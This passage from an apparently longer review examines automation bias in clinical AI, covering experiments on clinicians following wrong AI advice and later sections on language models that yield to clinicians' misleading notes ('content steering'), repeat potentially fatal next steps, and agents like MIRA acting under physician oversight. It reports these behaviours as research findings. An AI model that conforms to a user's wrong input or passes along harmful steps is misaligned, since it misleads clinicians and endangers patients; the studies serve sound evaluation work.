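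The radiologists also had AI suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without them. And a wrong BI-RADS category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. For example, confusing categories 1 and 2 does little harm because both lead back to routine screening. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions influence radiologists at every level of experience, but it gives little indication of how many patients this harms.

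An older experiment suggests that this influence isn't unique to AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Each participant received two pieces of wrong advice. Participants were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse than the supposed human advice but relied on it just as much, so asking doctors whether they trust a tool is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

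Individuals differed widely in how they did on the two cases with wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some of this variation is luck, since each person saw only two such cases. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow the wrong advice.

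Language models can mislead doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Physicians randomly assigned to receive deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received no planted errors.

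The most dramatic recent result is also the weakest, because it comes from only ten decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee et al., 2026) tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right in four of six decisions, and trainees were right in none of four.

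In one case, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw the software's suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who didn't see it. Several clinicians in both groups therefore missed or disregarded the answer in the notes.

### Missing what the AI did not flag

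Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no wrong advice on the screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers the tool had not marked. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

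However, the readers did not simply follow the tool. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without the marks to 39% with them, meaning they raised fewer false alarms. They may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the tool had marked. Their results for the 26 cancers that the tool did mark would help to test this.

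Eye-tracking offers only modest support for the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the cancers the tool had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie reports that fixations became shorter on cancers the tool missed, but the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports this for normal mammograms with false marks. Either way, the difference was 0.02 seconds, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity.

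An AI tool can cause clinicians to miss findings and still help overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. On average, they were better at telling the mammograms with cancer from those without it when they used AI.

Suppose a tool marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and the radiologist's sensitivity for the ten unmarked cancers falls from 71% to 39%. She then misses about three more of those ten than she would without the tool. She still finds more cancers overall if the marks raise her sensitivity for the other 90 by more than 3.6 percentage points. But if a new scanner causes the tool to miss 30 cancers in 100, she misses nearly ten more of those 30, and the marks have to raise her sensitivity for the other 70 by almost 14 points to make up for it. Distribution shift therefore harms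 patients in two ways, because the tool finds fewer cancers and the radiologist is less likely to find the ones it misses.

Chen and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their tools to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. If this meant more marks, reading would take longer. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

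### Rejecting correct advice

Experiments on automation bias usually test clinicians with wrong AI answers, so they reveal little about how often clinicians reject correct ones. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) instead used only chest X-rays that the AI had read correctly. They showed 20 X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Half showed a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. The doctors gave their own view of each X-ray before seeing the AI's output.

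In the subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI marked a pneumothorax, they chose to order a CT scan 211 times and chose not to 128 times (38%). Some of those 128 decisions may not have been rejections of the AI's finding, since a doctor who believed the AI might have seen no need for a scan. About 30% of all answers were logically inconsistent, which suggests that the questions confused people.

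Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers, for a dermatology experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

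The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| | Decisions | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times, but 61 times they kept a wrong answer when CORA's was right. Rejecting good advice therefore led to far more wrong answers than following bad advice did, partly because CORA was right so often.

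CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians did much better with it than without it, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. In terms of the earlier override formula, they corrected about a third of its errors and replaced about a tenth of its correct answers with wrong ones, which is too many for a tool this accurate. The questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, so its accuracy with real patients could be lower, which would make the physicians' willingness to override it more useful.

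### Judging before seeing the AI

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as radiologists did with PRAIM's safety-net alert, might reduce automation bias. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this order on 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

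Answering before rather than after seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to final accuracy. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians also did no better when they answered before consulting the AI than when the AI gave the first opinion.

Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians go first, because more physicians were "deferential" when the AI went first. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among those who also received explanations written by a language model. But the researchers counted physicians as deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI got right. Without AI, these physicians named the correct condition first only 11.5% of the time, so they would probably misdiagnose two or three cases that the AI got wrong even if it had no influence on them. If those cases were of ordinary difficulty, roughly three in four physicians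 who ignored the AI completely would get all of them wrong and so meet this part of the definition.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent commission errors either. In the dermatology experiment, every physician did this, and when CORA was wrong they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. Answering first should help more against omission errors, because the radiologist has searched the whole image before learning what the AI marked, but neither comparison of order tested this.

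Whether or not it improves accuracy, recording a clinician's answer before they see the AI's lets a hospital tell when the AI changed the clinician's mind and whether the change was for the better. Without that record, the hospital cannot distinguish a clinician who already agreed with the AI from one who gave way to it.

### Explanations

A widely reported result from a study by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, seems to contradict the common hope that a tool which explains its answers will help clinicians spot the wrong ones. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reported at the time that physicians who received explanations from a language model improved by 17.7%, compared with 25.8% for those who received only the AI's prediction.

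Both figures are percentage-point gains over a starting accuracy of about 11.5%, so both groups improved greatly. The 8.1-point gap between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. With four types of display, each group had fewer than 40 physicians on average. The result gives no reason to think these explanations improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that they reduce it.

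Physicians who saw the AI's explanations were better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a physician decide whether to ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient because wrong AI predictions barely lowered their accuracy, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. In a companion experiment, 623 members of the public had only to tell melanomas from moles. Their accuracy began at 69.7%, so they had much more to lose. Wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from the language model. Right predictions raised it by 8.6 and 13.4 points, respectively. On these figures, the explanation does more good than harm if the AI is right more than about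 58% of the time. A tool could easily exceed that threshold where its makers tested it but fall below it on unfamiliar patients.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. It randomised 457 US clinicians who were diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be chance, so the heatmaps did not reliably help clinicians notice that the model was wrong.

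A smaller study found a much larger benefit from heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that automation bias affected 36.1% of these altered cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

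Heatmaps may not work this well in practice, for two reasons. First, the radiologists always used heatmaps last, so they may have improved because they were seeing the mammograms for the third time. Second, the researchers altered the AI's suggestion but may have left its heatmap unchanged, so a radiologist could notice that a worrying category came with an unremarkable heatmap. When a real model makes an error, its heatmap and suggestion come from the same faulty analysis and may agree.

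Citations seem to persuade physicians more than heatmaps do. When CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Believing that a source supported CORA also helped them accept correct advice, raising the share of errors they corrected from 34% to 76.9%.

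The numbers are small, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a physician already convinced by CORA's answer may be more inclined to read its sources as supporting it. Still, the physicians checked the evidence, as reviewers are supposed to, and the check failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

### Showing uncertainty

Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, proposes showing radiologists the probability behind each of the AI's suggestions. This may help, because Gaube and colleagues found that physicians who relied on wrong advice felt less confident about it. A low probability on the screen might have been enough to make them reconsider.

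In the Nottingham study, the AI tool gave each area it marked a score out of 100. On one normal mammogram it marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged something without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, but nobody read the mammogram with the marks but without the scores, which would have helped test this. The researchers also chose this case as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

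The Turkish doctors also saw a score and still declined a scan in 128 cases. Leroy and colleagues let clinicians adjust how strictly the autism software applied its labels, but some found the control confusing. They cite research in which uncertainty cues helped users match their trust to a tool's reliability, and are adding such cues to their own software. None of the experiments described here compared the same advice with and without a probability, so they don't measure how much the number itself helps.

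Displaying the tool's uncertainty also makes things worse when the tool is confidently wrong, and it does little about omissions if the tool shows scores only for the areas it marks. The Nottingham tool showed nothing for areas that scored below 10, so a reader couldn't distinguish a cancer that scored 9 from healthy tissue that scored 0.

### Training and reasons for overriding

Training is probably the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence for it. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained in AI literacy, and *Augmentation or erosion?* emphasises that wrong advice still misled such physicians. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, so this doesn't show that the training was useless. A trial would have to randomise the training to measure its effect.

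Medical expertise seems to protect clinicians more than knowledge of AI does. In the study by Xu and colleagues, medical students relied on the AI more than primary care physicians did, and in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. But expertise takes years to acquire, and even those radiologists followed the wrong suggestions more often than not.

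Hospitals can also require clinicians to give a reason for an override, as in the thyroid case. This would probably discourage unwarranted rejections, which might help when the tool is very accurate. It would probably also encourage commission errors, because accepting the AI's answer would be quicker for a busy clinician than explaining an override. None of these experiments measured either effect.

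A fairer rule would require clinicians to give a reason whichever way they decide. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, cite research in which steps that deliberately slow decisions reduced automation bias. They propose showing clinicians two competing diagnoses, each with an argument for it, so that there is no single answer to accept. Their 2025 paper describes the experiment but reports no results. The dermatology experiment suggests some caution, because every physician in it had to assess the sources before giving a final answer, and many still accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported.

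### Loss of skill

All these remedies rely on clinicians recognising wrong answers, an ability that regular use of AI might erode. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI that highlights possible growths helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%.

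*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it for some examinations. In these colonoscopies without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Researchers who responded to the study pointed to workload, since busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the AI helped much less than in the randomised trials, or something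 besides lost skill had changed, such as the mix of patients.

Even if AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, it may have changed the doctors' habits without reducing their skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively when no boxes appear. She could correct that quickly once she knew about it, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

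The study is too weak to estimate how much skill clinicians will lose, but it is a reason to measure their unaided performance regularly. Losing skill would matter most in programmes that plan to return to human reading if the AI fails, because staff may rarely practise it. It would also matter for trainees, who could fail to develop the skill at all. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asks for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, according to AuntMinnie.

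### What the right to override is worth

The clinicians in these experiments had the authority to reject the AI's answer. Even so, the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment assigned the wrong category about four times in five when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Clinicians need this authority to correct an AI, but having it doesn't give them the independent judgement they also need.

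Clinicians may not notice when their judgement isn't independent. Fregosi and colleagues describe a *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own decisions, and propose asking clinicians separate questions about how much the system influenced them, whether the decision felt like their own, and how responsible they feel for it. The answers would be useful, but they can't establish that a judgement was independent, because a clinician can sincerely regard a decision as her own after the tool has changed it. In the autism study, clinicians were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right.

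The right to override lets a radiologist reject a mark she disagrees with, but it has almost no practical value when the AI fails to mark a cancer. She has nothing to reject, and she can't know whether she would have found the cancer if she had read the mammogram without the AI.

A hospital can estimate how useful its clinicians' right to override the AI is by having them read a sample of cases before they see its output, then comparing their first answers, their final answers and the eventual diagnoses. By this comparison, physicians in the dermatology experiment ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where Chanda and colleagues' model was wrong. Reading the sample would also give clinicians regular practice without AI and show whether their unaided accuracy was falling. However, it would take extra time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time.

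The right to override an AI tool is most useful to a clinician who has independent grounds for disagreeing with it, such as her own earlier examination or an old scan. A colleague who has only the tool's answer and the image it analysed has much less basis for overriding it, even though he has the same right to do so.

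## Conversational systems: physician sign-off and how far the model should yield

An endocrinologist can override a thyroid classifier, but she can't change its answer by talking to it, as she can with a conversational language model. If she types that the nodule hasn't grown in ten years, the model may revise its assessment, which is useful if she is right and harmful if she is wrong. A model that always yields to the clinician repeats her mistakes, but never yielding means ignoring facts that only she knows.

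The physician keeps her authority over the decision even when the model disagrees with her, because she can reject its answer. But if the model yields whenever she objects, she loses the check on her own judgement that it was meant to provide.

### How a clinician's notes change the answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how far models yield to clinician input. They tested 21 versions of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen on 61 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Versions of the same model differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. For each case, each version produced a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps.

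Each version did this 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's notes added, and 20 times with misleading notes added. The expert's notes listed several diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps. The misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

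With the expert's notes, all 21 model versions listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. With the misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, while Gemini 3 Pro's results at its high reasoning setting barely changed.

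Lopez and colleagues call this *content steering*: the model takes up a clinician's suggestions that it would not have produced alone and presents them as part of its own analysis. They distinguish it from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. Content steering is harder for a doctor to notice than open agreement, because her own suggestion may appear as the third item on the model's list.

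Part of the 20.4-point gain is probably echoing, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could have improved its score just by copying the whole list. The models did copy a good deal. The share of runs in which the model's list included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the same share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues say their design can't separate echoing from better reasoning.

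The gain also helps a clinician less than its size suggests. She already had the correct diagnosis on her list, so she learns nothing new from seeing it on the model's list, although it may help her choose if the model ranks it first. The 5.4-point loss occurs when she has missed the diagnosis and most needs the model to suggest it. That loss might be larger with other kinds of mistake, such as notes that give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, because the misleading notes only omitted the right one.

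### Arguing with the model

In a further experiment, each model chose a single diagnosis. The simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

The first two columns of figures below come from this experiment. The last three are calculated from them, for 100 disagreements in which either the model or the clinician is right.

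| | Yields when clinician is right | Yields when clinician is wrong | Model ends up right if clinician is right in 20 | In 50 | In 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 22 | 52 | 81 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 61 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% | 6% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Lopez and colleagues call models like GPT-4o "conformist" and the reasoning versions of GPT-5 "dogmatic". After arguing with a clinician, GPT-4o is about as accurate as she is, so it adds almost nothing to her judgement. The more yielding of the two GPT-5 versions does better than the other if the clinician is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. A specialist may well be right more often than that and a trainee less often, so the same version could suit one and harm the other.

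These rates come from short, polished arguments about published cases, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may strike a different balance. The wording of an argument also affected the models in ways a doctor could hardly predict. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one (46%) than when she only asserted it (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (43%) than without (74%).

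### What agreement is worth

Doctors often ask a colleague for a second opinion because two people who reach the same diagnosis separately are more likely to be right than one. Content steering undermines that independence, because if the clinician has typed her diagnosis before the model answers, the output she validates may be partly her own opinion.

The table shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the model and has a 70% chance of being right. She argues her case, and the model changes its answer to hers. With GPT-4o's rates, her chance of being right rises only to about 71%, because the model would have changed its answer almost as often if she had been wrong. With the rates for GPT-5 with more reasoning, it rises to about 91%, though that model would change its answer in only about one in five such arguments.

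A hospital could also overestimate the model's reliability if it judges it by how often clinicians and the model agree in its records. Content steering inflates that agreement, which would be highest for a model that repeats whatever clinicians type.

### Harmful suggestions

The misleading notes contained 246 next steps that could have harmed the patient, according to clinicians who graded them on a World Health Organization scale. The table gives the average share of these steps that the 21 versions repeated.

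| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous suggestions least often, but GPT-4o still repeated, at least once, 77.8% of those that could have led to death. Judging from the published percentages, this group contained only 27 suggestions, so its figures are rough.

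The table also overstates how much of the harm came from the clinician, because it includes steps that a model might have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once, but the misleading notes raised its overall rate of harmful suggestions by at most about half a percentage point.

Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs is a partial remedy (right-hand column). This removed most of the harmful steps and kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful ones. It works when a model picks up a bad suggestion only occasionally, but does much less when the model picks it up nearly every time. GPT-4o still passed along 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

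A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes and tested it on three models. It restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading notes, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 67.3% to 73.0%. The models still benefited from expert notes. The researchers also tried telling the model that its user was inexperienced, and combining the two warnings. On average, the models repeated 24.2% of moderately harmful steps in more than half of their runs without a warning, and 1.2% with the warnings.

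Warnings did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. It repeated 40.7% of them at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

Since expert notes kept their benefit, a hospital could add the statement to every query automatically. But the model could not then distinguish a confident specialist from a worried trainee. If clinicians entered their actual confidence, the model could take it into account, but this would not reveal when a confident doctor is wrong.

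### Who commits first

Content steering is a reason for hospitals to have the model answer before it sees the clinician's view, and the previous section gave a reason for the clinician to answer before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* and, as reported earlier, found no significant difference in physicians' overall scores.

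In the AI-first group, physicians pasted a written case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its diagnoses before giving their own. In the physician-first group, they wrote their answers first, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, then set out where the two analyses agreed and differed, and criticise each diagnosis.

The AI's output was often not independent of the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time in the physician-first group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, on a small sample, but the result fits what Lopez and colleagues later found with many more runs.

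The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the physician-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that matter most to a patient. Steering may help to explain this gap. If the AI in the physician-first group was partly repeating what physicians had written, it had fewer new ideas to offer them. Consulting it still helped these physicians more often than it hurt them, raising their scores on those parts in 52 cases and lowering them in 12.

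Hospitals could combine the two orders by using software that runs the model on the case alone, hides the result until the clinician has recorded her answer, and then shows her both. Neither group in the trial worked this way. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before entering human reasoning, at least for conformist models. They also warn that the model can still anchor on the clinician's view when it combines the two, so the software should keep the model's original list on screen beside any summary.

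The drawback of this arrangement is that a model given nothing from the clinician also lacks facts that only she has. She could reduce the problem by entering her findings but not her conclusions. For example, she could write "scan from ten years ago shows a nodule of the same size" rather than "benign nodule, unchanged", which includes her conclusion. Clinical notes usually mix the two, so somebody would have to separate them.

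### Physician sign-off on AI-led consultations

In these experiments, the clinician already had the facts of the case. A model can also collect them by interviewing the patient, and a physician can review the result later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

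g-AMIE first asks the patient about symptoms and medical history. It then forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. Throughout the conversation, a separate component checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or recommendation meant for that particular patient. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

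It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient containing a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no individual advice until the physician approves it, which means waiting for an answer the system has already drafted.

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, typing to g-AMIE or to a human clinician. The clinicians formed two comparison groups, one of early-career primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every draft without being told who had written it, and independent physicians rated the results.

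| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

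The gaps probably exaggerate g-AMIE's advantage over clinicians in ordinary practice. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients during a consultation, and these physicians had no training in withholding them. They also typed to actors, whom they couldn't examine. Vedadi and colleagues, all Alphabet employees, caution against using the results to judge how human clinicians perform in real clinics.

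When physicians reviewed g-AMIE's drafts, their edits improved the diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios when early-career physicians wrote the drafts, and in ten when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The earlier override formula would predict this difference, because g-AMIE's drafts were more accurate to begin with. Vedadi and colleagues note that the difference could also be due to regression to the mean, in which unusually good drafts tend to look worse on a second rating and unusually poor ones tend to look better.

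The reviewing physicians reported a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups. The independent raters disagreed with many of their choices, and judged that the patient message had not been edited appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or continuity of care, because the scenarios weren't tied to a real clinic.

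Diagnostic scores also don't measure everything a reviewer contributes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, reviewers were consistently able to correct invented or incorrectly recalled details of this kind. Reviewers also added urgent referrals, which can matter greatly to a patient without changing the diagnosis.

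Reviewers could refuse g-AMIE's draft, but they had limited means of finding out whether they should. A reviewer who has never met the patient can't easily notice what is missing. The transcript lets her check whether the note matches the conversation, but it doesn't contain answers to questions that g-AMIE didn't ask. Reviewers could request a follow-up consultation but couldn't send the patient a quick question, and some found this too restrictive.

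Physicians spent about 40% less time on review than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Some of that saving might disappear in practice if reviewers contacted patients more often. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those written by people.

Closer supervision takes more of a doctor's time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat system from the health company Alan, in which a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. The doctor can step in while the patient is still in the chat, but the number of doctors available to supervise limits how many conversations the service can handle.

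### MIRA: an agent that orders tests

A draft diagnosis can wait until a physician signs off on it, but some AI systems also act before they reach a diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, which works inside a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions the patient, orders blood tests and scans, interprets the results, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and arranges surgery or admission.

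The researchers tested MIRA on the records of real emergency patients with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Another AI program played the patient, answering only from the history in the notes. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working in the same simulation. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in training, scored 71.1%.

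This is a large difference, but the test suited software better than doctors. The physicians had to interview a chatbot and couldn't look at the patient. The chatbot's answers came from a history written up by another doctor, who had already done much of the work of drawing out and organising the symptoms. The test covered only eight conditions, so it provides little evidence of how MIRA would handle patients with other conditions.

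MIRA was also weaker on some common illnesses. In the full set of 574 cases, it correctly diagnosed 98.6% of patients with appendicitis but only 72.4% of those with pneumonia. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one recorded at discharge, which Ferber and colleagues acknowledge can be misleading when the notes are incomplete.

The experiment compared MIRA alone with physicians alone, so it didn't test physicians reviewing MIRA's work. MIRA's accuracy gives an idea of how hard that review would be. It got about 38 of the 311 cases wrong and 273 right. A physician who corrected half of the errors would fix 19 diagnoses, but she would lose that gain if she also wrongly changed 7% of the correct ones.

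TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) calls MIRA a "co-pilot" for doctors, and EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* reports that MIRA's developers expect such systems to work under supervision or with a physician's approval. That would match current practice. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and concluded that AI agents in healthcare work under near-total human oversight.

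If a physician approved only the final diagnosis from a system like MIRA, the patient might already have had an unnecessary scan or started the wrong drug. Requiring her approval for every order would interrupt her throughout the case. A hospital could let the agent order routine blood tests and require a signature for anything invasive or hard to reverse, but poorly chosen early tests could still misdirect the rest of the investigation.

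### The Kenyan trial

g-AMIE and MIRA both dealt with simulated patients. A trial in Kenya tested a language model in ordinary clinics, with the roles reversed, so that the clinician made the decisions and the AI reviewed them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report results for 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health between April and July 2025. This is the trial that Ranji cited against judging AI by its performance on diagnostic tasks.

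The clinics' patients see clinical officers, who work independently much as nurse practitioners do. According to ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the AI and 51 to use the same record system without it. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check officers' notes as they typed and flag possible problems. The officers decided what to do about each flag.

Michigan Public (2026) describes how this helped one officer, Njeri. While examining an infant, she heard a whooshing sound that suggested a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

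Reviewers who didn't know which patients were in the AI group rated the officers' diagnoses as more appropriate and their treatment plans as sounder in that group, according to epocrates. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

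Better diagnosis may still have modestly benefited patients, although a large benefit within two weeks is unlikely. Treatment failure was rare, so even with nearly 10,000 patients in the trial, chance alone could move the gap between the groups by more than half a percentage point. If the AI had cut failures by 16%, in line with the earlier fall in diagnostic errors, the rate would have dropped by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the trial would probably have missed it.

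Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Many patients in primary care recover whether or not the diagnosis is right. Others, like the infant with the heart defect, may not benefit from an early diagnosis until months or years later.

Content steering may have caused AI Consult to miss some errors that it would have flagged from the symptoms and findings alone. The tool read notes that could include the officer's own diagnosis, and GPT-4o was among the most easily steered models that Lopez and colleagues tested. Penda could test this by running the model on old notes with the diagnosis removed and counting how many more errors it flags.

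## Expert review when the correct diagnosis is disputed

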